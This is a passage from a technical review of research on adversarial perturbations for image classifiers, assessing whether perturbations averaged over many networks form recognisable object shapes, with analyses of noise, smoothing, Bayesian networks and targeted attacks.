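V′ = ε · sign(V) if |V| > 0.8 × the average of |V|, and V′ = 0 otherwise,

with ε = 0.03. If the values follow a bell curve, this rule keeps about 52% of them. For the averaged CW perturbations, the test models' mean accuracy fell from 94% to 20%, so the stronger values are enough to fool the networks most of the time.

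The team then filled the empty positions with +0.03 or −0.03 at random, which lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 16%. They concluded that the recognisable information, not the noise, is critical. In an ImageNet example, they removed every value smaller than the average, and ResNet-50 still mistook a wallet for a mailbag.

The thresholding test answers part of the objection about signs, because it shows that the attack does not need the faint pixels. But it does not show that those pixels were harmless, because the team replaced the signs the attack had computed for them with random ones. Random signs should have little effect even if the original ones had a large effect. Restoring the original signs would be the better comparison.

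The strong pixels also don't have to be on the object, as the daisy shows. We would need to know how much of the effect usually comes from the strongest pixels before concluding that the remaining pixels fool the networks because they form a picture.

A minority of pixels can have a large effect on a single network. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) tested a noisy form of the fast gradient sign method on one network each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used the correct signs for only the 30% of values with the largest gradients and random signs for the rest. This made the networks misclassify about 70% of the images.

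Their attack did not average over networks, and the ImageNet gradients of single networks generally look like noise. One would therefore expect many perturbations to keep working after thresholding, with or without a recognisable object in them. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger in one respect, because the test models were not used to make the perturbation. It shows that the strongest values in the average transfer well, but not whether they do so because they look like the object.

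### Agreement between attacks

Menn and colleagues also compared the perturbations that different attacks produce for the same photograph. If all the attacks weaken the same key features, their perturbations should resemble one another. Noise would hide this resemblance in a perturbation from one network, but averaging perturbations from several networks should reveal it.

They calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of BIM, CW and DeepFool perturbations, using only the part inside the object, and averaged the results over the 200 photographs. The similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 for single-model perturbations and from 0.43 to 0.64 for perturbations averaged with noise.

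Even the lowest of these values is far above what chance would produce, since two unrelated random patterns covering half of a 224 by 224 image would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.004 of zero. The attacks therefore agree to some extent before averaging and considerably more after it, as the team predicted.

The agreement is still far from complete. The squared cosine similarity is the share of one perturbation's squared size that a rescaled copy of the other can account for, and it is about 2% to 10% for the single-model perturbations and 18% to 41% for the averages. Much of each averaged perturbation is therefore either specific to the attack or noise that averaging did not remove.

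Agreement between attacks could also arise without recognisable features. All three attacks follow gradients to reduce the true class's advantage over the others. On a linear classifier with two classes, BIM and DeepFool would agree on whether to raise or lower each pixel value and differ only in how much. The two perturbations would be similar even if the weights looked like static to a person.

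The averages for the three attacks also came from the same 270 source models. Any peculiarities those models share, perhaps because many belong to the same design families, would appear in all three averages and make them more alike. This probably does not explain the whole increase in similarity, because the single-model perturbations shared a source too, ResNet-50, and were much less similar to each other. The averages also fooled test models outside the set, so they must contain more than the source models' shared peculiarities.

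To test how much of the similarity between the BIM and CW perturbations comes from their shared source models, the team could average each attack's perturbations over a separate group of models, with no model family in both groups. If the similarity stayed near its present level, the perturbations would reflect something that networks have in common more generally. Comparing the backgrounds in the same way would show whether the perturbations are more alike on the object than elsewhere, as the masking explanation predicts.

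## Why averaging across networks can bring out a shape

Averaging weakens the noise that differs between networks and keeps what the perturbations share. A short calculation shows how large this effect can be, and why Menn and colleagues needed many networks, not just many noisy copies of each photograph.

### Separating the shared part from the noise

Take one pixel value of the photograph, and let Vᵢⱼ be the change that an attack makes to it using network i and noisy copy j. This change has three parts:

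Vᵢⱼ = s + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ.

The shared part, s, is the average change over all networks of the kind used. The part aᵢ is specific to network i and is the same for all its copies, while bᵢⱼ differs from copy to copy. This split is always possible, whether or not s looks like an object, because s is an average and the other two parts are deviations from it.

Suppose that aᵢ has a standard deviation of A, that bᵢⱼ has a standard deviation of B, and that all these deviations are independent. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Adding up the parts peculiar to m networks therefore gives a variance of mA². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves A²/m. With n copies per network, the same steps leave B²/(mn) for the parts peculiar to the copies. The noise remaining in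 the average therefore has a variance of

A²/m + B²/(mn),

while s is unchanged.

Suppose the shared part has size 1 and A and B are both 10. The noise in a single perturbation is then √(100 + 100), or about 14.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the shared part divided by the size of the noise) is about 0.07. The table gives the ratio for other numbers of networks and copies. The sizes are invented, but the ImageNet experiment did use 270 networks with ten copies each.

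| Networks | Copies per network | Perturbations | Remaining noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 14.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| 270 | 1 | 270 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 270 | 10 | 2,700 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| 2,700 | 1 | 2,700 | 0.27 | 3.67 |

These ratios are for one pixel value, but a person takes in many pixels at once. If the shared part darkens a patch of 100 pixels and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the ratio for the patch is ten times higher, or about 0.7 for a single perturbation and 16 for the full average. A shape can therefore be visible even when the noise at each pixel is as strong as the signal.

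### Why more copies cannot replace more networks

Extra copies reduce only the noise that differs between copies. With one network, the A² term stays the same however many copies the attack uses, so 2,700 copies raise the ratio only from 0.07 to 0.10. Spreading 2,700 perturbations over 270 networks raises it to 1.57, and even unlimited copies on those networks would raise it only to 1.64. Using 2,700 networks once each would raise it much more, but the collection that Menn and colleagues used had only 274.

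How much the copies help depends on where the noise comes from. If A were 2 and B were 14, a single perturbation would still have a ratio of 0.07, but averaging 1,000 copies through one network would raise the ratio to 0.49.

In their 2022 preprint, Menn and colleagues averaged the BIM perturbations for up to 1,000 noisy copies of an image, using a single network. The noise faded as they added copies, and a recognisable shape emerged. This shape was less complete than the one from many networks with 20 copies each, and the perturbation did not transfer well to other networks.

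With A and B both at 10, one network should not have produced a visible improvement, but it did. Either most of the noise in its perturbations varied from copy to copy, or the part specific to that network also resembled the object.

### How partial features could combine

The incomplete shape fits Menn and colleagues' other proposal, that each network learns only some of the useful features. They attribute this to networks' limited capacity and to training that does not find the best possible weights.

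The same arithmetic applies to features that are missing from some perturbations. Suppose half of all networks rely on a car's wheels, and the wheels appear at strength 1 in those networks' perturbations and not at all in the others. The average over 270 networks contains the wheels at a strength of about 0.50, give or take 0.03. If a different half rely on the roof, the average also contains the roof at a similar strength, even if no single perturbation contains both. With only one network, extra copies cannot add a feature that the network never learned.

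However, the average may not reveal every feature. A feature that only 5% of the networks use appears at a strength of 0.05, and the remaining noise may hide it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer a theory of why networks would learn different features. They wanted to explain why an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, is more accurate than its members, even when the networks share a design and training data and differ only in random choices such as their starting weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, ten ResNet-34 networks had an average accuracy of 71.7% individually but reached 76.9% as an ensemble. Their individual accuracies were nearly equal, so the improvement did not come just from compensating for a few badly trained members.

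Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that many images have a "multi-view" structure, with several features that are each enough to identify the class. For example, a network can recognise a car from its wheels, headlights or windows alone. In their simplest example, each class has two features. Both appear in 80% of the class's images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%.

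A network quickly learns one of the two features, and its random starting weights determine which. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images. The remaining images are too few for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorises them by their noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but only 90% on new ones. Another network may learn the other feature, and an ensemble of enough networks will almost certainly cover both.

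They prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent on artificial data with many classes. Each class has two features, and all features are at right angles to one another. If μ is the share of images with only one clear feature, a single network misclassifies about μ/2 of new images, while the ensemble misclassifies at most μ/100.

Their experiments suggest that real networks behave similarly. Heatmaps show ten ResNet-34 networks using different parts of the same cars. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on only one-eighth of the channels in an intermediate layer of another network. The ensemble apparently recovered much of what its members lacked, since for one design the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of the ensemble fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

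Allen-Zhu and Li studied outputs, but their model extends easily to perturbations. In the model, a network stores learned features in its weights, and the input gradient is a weighted sum of those weights. An attack on a network that learned only the wheels would therefore mostly change the wheels. Averaging perturbations across networks would add changes to the headlights, from networks that learned those instead.

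The theorem assumes networks that differ only in their starting weights. This holds in the MNIST experiment, but the theorem has less to explain there because many single-network perturbations already show digits. The 270 ImageNet networks have many designs, which might make their features more varied, but the theorem does not cover networks that differ in design.

The theorem also doesn't require features that people can recognise. Its features are directions in the space of pixel values, and wheels and headlights are only illustrations. If networks instead relied on patterns that people cannot recognise, as Ilyas and colleagues argue they do, averaging would combine those patterns just as well.

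Knowledge distillation, which trains a single network to reproduce an ensemble's outputs, could be used to test the missing-features account. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the distilled network learns all the ensemble's features. Distillation raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 73.7%, so it probably passes on at least some of them. If missing features hide the object, perturbations from a distilled network should show a more complete shape than those from an ordinary network, given the same number of noisy copies.

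### Noise in directions that training leaves open

Research on Bayesian neural networks suggests why the parts of a perturbation peculiar to each network might cancel out. Natural images make up a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values, and training teaches a network little about the rest.

Suppose that every picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal, and that the correct score is their sum. A network that computes x₁ + x₂ is correct on every picture, and so are networks that compute 5x₁ − 3x₂ or −3x₁ + 5x₂. The input gradient of the second network is (5, −3), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (4, −4). The (1, 1) part changes both pixels equally and so leads to another possible picture, while the (4, −4) part pushes them apart, towards pictures that never occur. The gradient of the third network is (−3, 5), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (−4, 4). Averaging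 the second and third gradients cancels the (4, −4) and (−4, 4) parts and leaves (1, 1).

Ordinary training can lead to the same cancellation in this example. Because the two pixels are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Averaged over many networks, the positive and negative differences would cancel. This resembles Menn's suggestion in the thesis that training leaves gradient noise in place because the noise hardly affects the score.

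In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues make a more general argument about Bayesian networks, which replace a single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. This distribution, called the posterior, depends on how well each set of weights fits the training data. Carbone and colleagues argue that for any network whose gradient points away from natural images, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If both are equally probable, their gradients cancel in the average.

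The argument assumes unlimited training data, extremely large and fully trained networks, no initial preference for particular weights, and averaging over the exact posterior. Under these assumptions, the whole averaged gradient would vanish, leaving no visible shape. This is because a perfectly trained network has zero loss on every natural image, so its loss does not change between natural images.

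In a later version of the theory, a shape can remain after averaging. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide Bayesian networks. They assume that the natural data form a linear subspace, such as the line x₁ = x₂. The proof holds for any amount of training data, but it shows only that the part of the gradient pointing away from the data vanishes. The part along the data can remain if the network still makes errors.

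They tested this on artificial data lying on that line. For a Bayesian network with 512 hidden neurons, the gradient pointing away from the line averaged 0.013, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. The two networks' gradients along the line were proportionally much closer, at 1.20 and 1.53 respectively.

This could help explain why averaged perturbations of photographs are easier to recognise. A change along the natural images turns one plausible picture into another, perhaps by making a shark's fin paler, while a change away from them is more likely to look like static. This is an interpretation, because neither theorem concerns what people can see.

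The 270 downloaded networks are also far from meeting the theorems' conditions. Each has a single set of weights from ordinary training, and photographs do not form a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that averaging over an arbitrary collection of networks is not enough, because networks with opposite gradients must be equally common. Carbone and colleagues expect no such protection from networks trained on different random resamples of the data, because their differences would lie along the natural images.

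Even Bayesian networks do not seem to achieve full cancellation in practice. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accept the theory for unlimited data but attribute the reported resistance to attacks to coding errors in the earlier experiments. After correcting the errors, they found no evidence of built-in robustness. Simple gradient attacks also fooled the Bayesian networks they trained themselves, including some trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available for sampling from the posterior. The theory may therefore explain why some noise cancels, but it does not reliably predict how much will remain after averaging over real networks.

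### What else the networks share

The variance calculation cannot tell the outline of a shark from a defect that appears in every network's perturbation, because both belong to s.

Averaging rules out one trivial source of outlines, in which every network makes large changes along the shark's edge but lightens or darkens it at random. Those changes would cancel, so the outline survives only if the networks' changes tend to match in direction as well as location. They could still match for reasons other than the networks having learned what sharks look like. For example, studies of saliency maps suggest that a network's architecture alone can produce outlines.

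In the 2022 preprint, Menn and colleagues report streaks in the background of some averaged BIM and DeepFool perturbations. They found it puzzling that different networks produced similar streaks that seemed unrelated to the photograph. The streaks were not obvious with CW, so the choice of attack appears to matter. Averaging over copies can also preserve unwanted patterns. When the team added stronger noise to 1,000 copies and used a single network, the object became less clear and a grid-like pattern emerged.

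Another of their experiments bears on whether the networks are independent. They gave 100 MNIST networks images of Gaussian noise and used targeted attacks to make the networks classify the noise as particular digits. They did this once with the same noise image for every network and once with a different image for each. Recognisable digits emerged both times, but using the same image gave sharper digits and larger background streaks. If the networks had responded to the noise independently, the two averages should have looked alike.

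Menn and colleagues infer that networks with different starting weights end up with similar weights. Their results can be explained without this inference, because networks with different weights can respond in the same way. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections rearranges the weights but leaves the output unchanged. The experiment suggests that different networks can respond to the same patterns in an image that contains no object.

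Whether the networks receive the same noisy copies also matters. In the 2023 formula, each network has its own noise, but in the 2022 formula, every network receives the same copies. Under the 2022 formula, any response to a copy's noise that the networks shared would shrink only with more copies, not with more networks.

Both preprints justify averaging by describing the noise in different networks' perturbations as "likely" independent. Independence is doubtful in the ImageNet experiment, because the networks learned largely from the same photographs and many probably belong to the same design family.

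Even slight similarity would matter. Suppose the parts peculiar to any two networks had a correlation of just 0.01, and count what they share as noise instead of as part of s. The variance of the network noise would then be

A² × [0.01 + 0.99/m].

With the earlier sizes, 270 networks would reduce this noise only as much as 73 independent ones. The signal-to-noise ratio for 270 networks with ten copies each would be 0.84 instead of 1.57, and adding more networks could never raise it above 1. The leftover pattern would also be the same in every large average, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a real feature.

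Adding more networks from the same collection would therefore not show where the shared part comes from. Comparing separate averages from unrelated model families would be more informative, especially if each family were also trained on different photographs of the same classes. Patterns specific to one design or training set should then differ between the averages.

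## Whether the shapes persist without added noise

Every averaged perturbation that Menn and colleagues scored for recognisability came from noisy copies of an image. They added the noise to get more perturbations out of a limited number of networks, but averaging over noisy copies also, in effect, replaces each network with a smoother version of itself. If the shapes appeared only after this smoothing, they would be weak evidence about ordinary perturbations, which attackers compute from the original image.

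### What smoothing does to a gradient

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wanted clearer saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a network's answer. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. They suspected that this map looks noisy because the gradient changes sharply with very small changes to the input.

To illustrate this, they moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a noisy copy of itself. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the first and last images looked the same to a person. The network classified every image correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked changed considerably. To address this, they added different Gaussian noise to many copies of the photograph, computed the gradient for each copy, and averaged the results.

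This average estimates the gradient of a different function, the smoothed score, which is the average score the network gives to all possible noisy copies. If the photograph changes by a small amount d, every noisy copy changes by the same d, because its noise stays fixed. The score of each copy then changes by its own gradient multiplied by d. The average score therefore changes by the average gradient multiplied by d, which gives

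∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + N), where f_σ(x) = average of f(x + N).

Here f is the network's score for one class, f_σ is the smoothed score, N is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input.

For example, suppose a network gives a one-pixel picture of value x the score x + 0.01 sin(500x), a steady rise with a tiny ripple. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it repeats every 0.013 and makes the slope swing between −4 and 6. Averaging the score over noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 cancels the ripple, because the noise covers several of its cycles, and leaves a slope of almost exactly 1.

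Averaging over networks can also remove the ripple. If its peaks fall at different values of x in each of 270 networks, the average slope without noise is 1, give or take about 0.2. But if all the networks have the same ripple, averaging over them leaves it intact, and only adding noise to the input removes it. Noise could then reveal a shape that no noise-free average would show.

The formula is exact for gradients but only a rough guide to finished attacks. BIM, for example, uses only the sign of the gradient at each step. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.1 for nine copies and −5 for the tenth, the average gradient is negative, but the first BIM step brightens the pixel in nine of the ten copies. The team's correction of the scores does not prevent smoothing, because it adds a constant to each score, which leaves the gradients of the scores unchanged.

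Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, because nobody knows what a correct saliency map should look like. For Inception v3, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range generally worked well, and more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Menn and colleagues used weaker noise, at 2% or 5% of the range. This noise could still smooth the gradients considerably, because the fluctuations Smilkov and colleagues plotted occurred over even shorter distances.

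Clearer maps are not necessarily more accurate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad is slightly less precise about the image itself than the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues warn that their maps may look sharper for reasons other than accuracy, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. If noise weakened the gradient more in a plain sky than on a textured animal, that difference alone could produce an outline of the animal.

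*AdaptGrad* (2024) describes a further problem. Some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and these add extra noise to the map. In a simple experiment, the proportion of this extra noise reached 12.62%. The effect should be smaller with the weaker noise in the averaging experiment. If a photograph's pixel values ranged evenly from 0 to 1, noise of 0.02 would push about 1.6% of them out of range, and noise of 0.05 about 4%. The share would be larger in nearly white and nearly black areas.

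In one example in the thesis, the averaged perturbation changed with the amount of added noise. Menn used one network and averaged the perturbations for 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph of a broom. With noise of 0.05, the average had sharp lines like bristles, although they did not all run in the same direction as in the photograph. With noise of 0.5, only the broom's rough outline was left.

The noise also changed the spacing of the grid pattern that appears in averages from a single network, from one pixel at a noise level of 0.1 to about 30 pixels at 0.5. Menn attributes the grid to convolution, in which a network slides small filters across the image, because overlapping filters count some pixels more often than others. Menn also suggests that stronger noise gives more influence to layers near the output, but does not settle how this happens. The wider grid fits this suggestion because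 it repeats seven times across the image, and networks such as ResNet-50 reduce the image to a 7 by 7 grid before their final layer.

Menn and colleagues saw a faint version of the grid even at 0.05, the noise level they used for CW and DeepFool on ImageNet. The grid shows that some of the structure in these averages comes from how the networks process the image, and that the form of this structure depends on the noise, although the grid does not look like a shark or a broom.

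### The repeat on unaltered photographs

To check whether the noise was responsible for the shapes, Menn and colleagues repeated parts of the ImageNet experiment without it. They used the same 270 source models but computed only one perturbation per network, so each average contained 270 perturbations instead of 2,700. Without noise, ten runs on the same photograph and network would give ten identical perturbations, because BIM, CW and DeepFool do not rely on random choices.

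Without added noise, the shapes were still visible, though fainter. Menn and colleagues report seeing them throughout the experiment, not just in the published examples. The daisy from the thesis also looks much the same without noise, with the strong values still mostly in the background.

The team also repeated the contour test and the comparison between attacks. The table gives the range across BIM, CW and DeepFool for each setting, except for the human test, which used only the BIM averages. The accuracies for the object and background parts are for ε = 0.02. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 81.8%.

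| Measurement | One network, no noise | 270 networks, no noise | 270 networks, ten noisy copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations per average | 1 | 270 | 2,700 |
| Accuracy with object part only | Not reported | 32.9–39.2% | 32.2–37.0% |
| Accuracy with background part only | Not reported | 65.0–69.8% | 60.6–69.0% |
| Cosine similarity between attacks | 0.13–0.31 | 0.40–0.58 | 0.43–0.64 |
| Perturbations VGG-16 recognised | 4.5–5.5% | Not reported | 38.0–56.0% |
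| Perturbations people recognised | Not reported | Not reported | 80.7% |

Without added noise, the object part of the perturbation still reduced accuracy far more than the background part did, and the gap widened as ε increased. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell as low as 11.3% with the object part, while accuracy with the background part levelled off between 61.4% and 66.9%.

Menn also compared the two parts at equal area by gradually growing or shrinking each one. The object part lowered accuracy more, both with and without noise, so neither the noise nor a difference in area explains its larger effect.

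The accuracies are less informative about whether people can see the object. Leaving out the noise and nine-tenths of the perturbations made the pictures visibly fainter but raised both ends of the object part's accuracy range only slightly, by 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. A perturbation can evidently become harder to recognise while losing very little of its strength.

The similarity results give a better idea of what the noise contributes. Averaging over networks without noise produces most of the increase in similarity, and including noisy copies adds only a few hundredths. If smoothing had created most of what the attacks have in common, recognisable or not, the noise-free averages should have been much less alike.

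Menn and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because they had too few source models. This matters little for MNIST, where single networks produced recognisable digits without noise or averaging. For CIFAR-10, it is unclear whether 66 networks would be enough without noise. In an early version of the 2022 preprint, which covered only these two datasets, the team wrote that averaging over a limited number of networks "cannot achieve the desired goals". On ImageNet, 270 networks produced visible shapes without noise, but that is about four times as many as the team had for CIFAR-10.

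### Attacks that search at random

Menn and colleagues also left out the noise when they tested the Square and One-pixel attacks. These attacks are randomised, so repeated runs on the same photograph and network give different perturbations, and the team could average over many runs.

For the Square attack, the researchers ran 100 attacks per network, which gave about 27,000 perturbations for each photograph, ten times as many as in the main experiment. Each average took about five hours to compute on an RTX 3090 graphics card, so they limited the test to 40 photographs, two from each class. The attack normally starts from a pattern of stripes, to which convolutional networks are especially sensitive. They started from a blank perturbation instead, so that any shape would have to come from the search.

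The object was often visible in the averages, even though the attack never used a gradient. It was unclear in some cases, such as the tree frog and the shark. Menn suggests that the shapes of these objects may be too complex, or that the networks may rely mainly on their edges, which are hard to build up from square patches.

The Square results show that neither Gaussian noise nor gradients are necessary for a visible shape. They are less useful for judging the effect of smoothing, because the attack is not very sensitive to small ripples in the score. It compares the scores before and after changing pixels by up to 0.05. In the one-pixel example, the steady rise adds 0.05 to the score over a change of that size, while the ripple alters it by at most 0.02. The attack would therefore mostly follow the steady rise, much as a gradient attack does after smoothing. The patches also change neighbouring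 pixels together, which leaves less static for averaging to remove.

For the One-pixel attack, Menn and colleagues let each perturbation change three pixels. They ran the attack ten times per network on ten photographs, each from a different class. Each average took about 80 hours to compute on a Tesla V100. It combined 2,700 perturbations, which together could change at most 8,100 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, so any object in the average must appear as scattered, separate points. They report that the masking effect is visible in these averages too.

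The One-pixel averages could resemble the photograph even if the attack did not find features of the object. In its original form, the attack gives a pixel a new colour anywhere within the valid range, however far it is from the old one. If the new values were random and averaged 0.5, a light pixel with a value of 0.9 would change by −0.4 on average, and a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 by +0.4. After inversion, the light pixel would look light and the dark one dark, just as with clipping. Menn and colleagues do not list any change to this step in their settings. Unless they changed it, the One-pixel averages are weak evidence that the attack found features of the object.

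### Comparing equal numbers of perturbations

The noise-free averages make it unlikely that Gaussian noise alone creates the shapes. It is much less certain how recognisable the shapes are without added noise, because Menn and colleagues don't report how well either people or VGG-16 recognised the noise-free averages. They rely on their own inspection of the pictures, and a faint outline is easier to see for someone who knows what the photograph shows.

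It is also unclear why the shapes were fainter. Menn and colleagues point to the smaller number of perturbations, which is reasonable. If the noise in each perturbation were independent, averaging 270 of them would leave about 3.2 times as much noise as averaging 2,700. But the averages made without added noise also lacked smoothing, so either difference could have made the shapes fainter.

A fairer comparison would use one noisy copy per network. Both averages would then use 270 perturbations from the same networks, so any difference in clarity would come from the input noise. The main experiment already produced the noisy perturbations, so the comparison would need no new attacks if the team kept them.

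In the one-pixel example, the two averages would be about equally clear if each network had its own ripple, but the average from noisy copies would be much clearer if all the networks had the same ripple. Comparing that average with the full average of 2,700 would then show how much the extra copies help.

VGG-16 could score all three sets of pictures with little extra work. The team applied a factor of 0.5 before testing, which might suit some sets better than others, so choosing a factor for each set using separate photographs would be fairer. With 200 photographs and scores near 50%, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance, although comparing the results photograph by photograph might detect a smaller difference.

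In the test on people, each participant should see only one version of any photograph, because seeing a clear shark would make a fainter one easier to recognise later. Some participants should also see perturbations from a single network, to provide the baseline the original test lacked. If people still named most of the noise-free averages correctly, the recognisable shapes would not depend on the added noise. A score near the 5% expected from guessing would suggest that the outlines Menn and colleagues saw were visible mainly to people who already knew what to look for.

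## Targeted attacks and attacks built on many models at once

An untargeted attack can succeed just by weakening the object in the photograph, which is the masking effect. A targeted attack has to make the network assign the photograph to one particular wrong class, so weakening the object is rarely enough. When Menn and colleagues averaged targeted perturbations, they found that the result added features of the target class to the photograph, which they call the generation effect.

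### From cat to tiger and from hen to cock

The 2023 preprint shows two ImageNet examples of the targeted CW attack, with perturbations averaged over many networks and noisy copies as before. In the first, the photograph shows a Siamese cat and the target class is "tiger". The averaged perturbation makes the cat's fur orange, strengthens its stripes and changes its eyes from blue to orange. In the second, the photograph shows a hen and the target class is "cock". The crest becomes larger and redder, the feathers become brighter, and a green patch appears below the head. Perturbations from a single network produce these changes less clearly.

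Menn and colleagues display targeted perturbations differently from untargeted ones. They scale up the perturbation until its highest value is 0.5, half the full pixel range, and add it to the photograph. The cat's body in the resulting picture therefore comes from the photograph, and only the colours and stripes from the perturbation. It is unclear whether anyone would recognise a tiger in the perturbation alone, and the preprint reports no recognition test of targeted perturbations with people or a classifier. The crest is probably the best evidence in the two pictures, because it appears exactly where a cock's crest belongs.

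### Why distant pairs may cancel

Menn and colleagues deliberately chose closely related classes. A cock differs from a hen in a few standard ways, and the photograph determines where those differences go. For example, any network that adds to the crest has to do it at the top of the hen's head. If the attack's target is a snake and the photograph shows a car, the photograph doesn't determine where the snake's features go. One network might add coils to the bonnet, while another adds a snake's head beside a wheel.

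If each of 270 networks added a snake at full strength in one of ten places, the average would contain ten snakes at about a tenth of the strength. Where the snakes overlapped, one network might brighten a pixel that another darkened, which would weaken the snakes further. A crest that every network added in the same place would keep its full strength.

This explanation is reasonable, but choosing pairs of similar classes limits what the examples can show. A Siamese cat already looks somewhat like a tiger, and the preprint doesn't report how many other pairs the team tried. The two examples show that averaged targeted perturbations can contain recognisable features, but they don't show that this is usually the case.

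The explanation for distant pairs is also untested. If an average shows no visible snake, the networks' perturbations could contain snakes in different places, or nothing a person would recognise. Averaging a single network's perturbations over many noisy copies of the car would help to separate these possibilities. Any snake should appear in roughly the same place each time, so it should survive the averaging.

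### Digits from noise

The evidence is stronger on MNIST, where Menn and colleagues ran targeted attacks on all ten digits for their 2022 preprint. They again chose targets that required changing only part of the digit, such as 0 to 6, 3 to 5 and 4 to 9. For those three pairs, a perturbation from a single network made the digit look like the target once they had enlarged the perturbation for display. Averaging made more of the digits readable. The perturbations erased some strokes and added others, so they involved both masking and generation.

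In the experiment with pure Gaussian noise images as inputs, perturbations averaged over 100 networks contained readable digits, while those from a single network contained only incomplete digits that were hard to recognise.

The input contained no digit, so these digits cannot be copies of something in it. Copying is hard to rule out for untargeted attacks, where the recognisable shape is always that of the photographed object. The digits also appeared when every network received the same noise image, so smoothing over many noisy copies cannot be the cause.

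However, MNIST avoids the problem of distant pairs. Its digits are all centred and about the same size, so the position of a 7 can vary little from one network to another. The 100 networks also shared one design. The experiment shows that different networks can produce the same complete shape when its position is more or less fixed, which is seldom true of ImageNet photographs.

### One network and many photographs

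Recognisable patterns can also appear without averaging over networks. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) computed a single perturbation that pushes many photographs towards the same target class on one network. They reasoned that a perturbation that has to work on hundreds of photographs should reflect what the network has learned about the target, whereas one made for a single photograph mostly reflects the peculiarities of that photograph.

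For each perturbation, they drew 256 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and chose one more as a "seed". Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. It applies the current perturbation to the seed and a random batch of the other photographs.
2. It computes the input gradient for the target class on each photograph and averages them, giving the seed as much weight as the rest of the batch together.
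3. It combines this average with those from earlier steps to get a steadier direction.
4. It tries a step in that direction and one in the opposite direction, and keeps whichever gives the target class a higher average probability.
5. It shrinks the perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds 10.

The attack first runs until the average probability of the target class reaches 80%. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 10, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, would change each value by about 0.026, slightly more than the steps of 0.02 in the averaging experiment.

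A second procedure then sharpens the result. It feeds the perturbation itself into the network's convolutional layers and finds the regions that produce the strongest response. It multiplies the perturbation by five in those regions and sets it to zero elsewhere. The attack then continues, and the sharpening repeats every 50 steps until step 300.

The published perturbations for VGG-16 contain patterns that people can connect with the target class. Jalwana and colleagues left photographs of the target class out of the sample for these examples, so the patterns must come from the network. Different seeds gave different patterns for the same class. Jalwana and colleagues also show examples for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, and report that other networks classified the perturbations as the target class with high confidence.

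The sharpening step uses no outside information about what the target looks like, but it may make an object stand out more by deleting what surrounds it. Sharpening doesn't seem to create the patterns, because in an example for the class "nail" they were already emerging before it was applied. However, the evidence is a set of selected pictures, and Jalwana and colleagues did not test whether people could name the objects without seeing the labels.

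One of their experiments shows why consistent position matters. They covered the same area of every photograph with a plain grey or coloured patch, which made the gradients there more alike. Features of the target class, a centipede, then appeared in or near the patch. This fits Menn and colleagues' explanation of why a crest survives averaging and a snake may not, except that here the gradients came from different photographs instead of different networks.

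These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single network's features are too incomplete to recognise. Averaging over photographs cannot add a feature that the network never learned, yet the patterns were clear enough to see. Perhaps a single network has learned enough features of a class to produce a recognisable object, but the perturbation for any one photograph uses only a few of them to change the classification.

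### Moving a whole class

*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, the 2021 follow-up by Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, adds an attack with a more conventional aim. It computes one perturbation that makes a network classify a whole class of photographs, such as ostriches, as another, such as zebras. Half of each batch comes from the source class, and its gradients push the predictions towards the target class. The other half comes from other classes, and its gradients push the predictions towards the correct labels, to minimise the perturbation's effect on those classes.

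Akhtar and colleagues tested ten pairs of classes on four ImageNet networks, using validation photographs that had not been used to compute the perturbations. They limited the perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 15 or an L2 norm of 4,500, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. In the table, "success" is the share of source-class photographs that the network assigned to the target class, and "leakage" is the share of photographs from other classes that it assigned to the target class.

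| Network | Success, L-infinity limit | Leakage, L-infinity limit | Success, L2 limit | Leakage, L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.6% | 29.9% | 87.4% | 30.4% |
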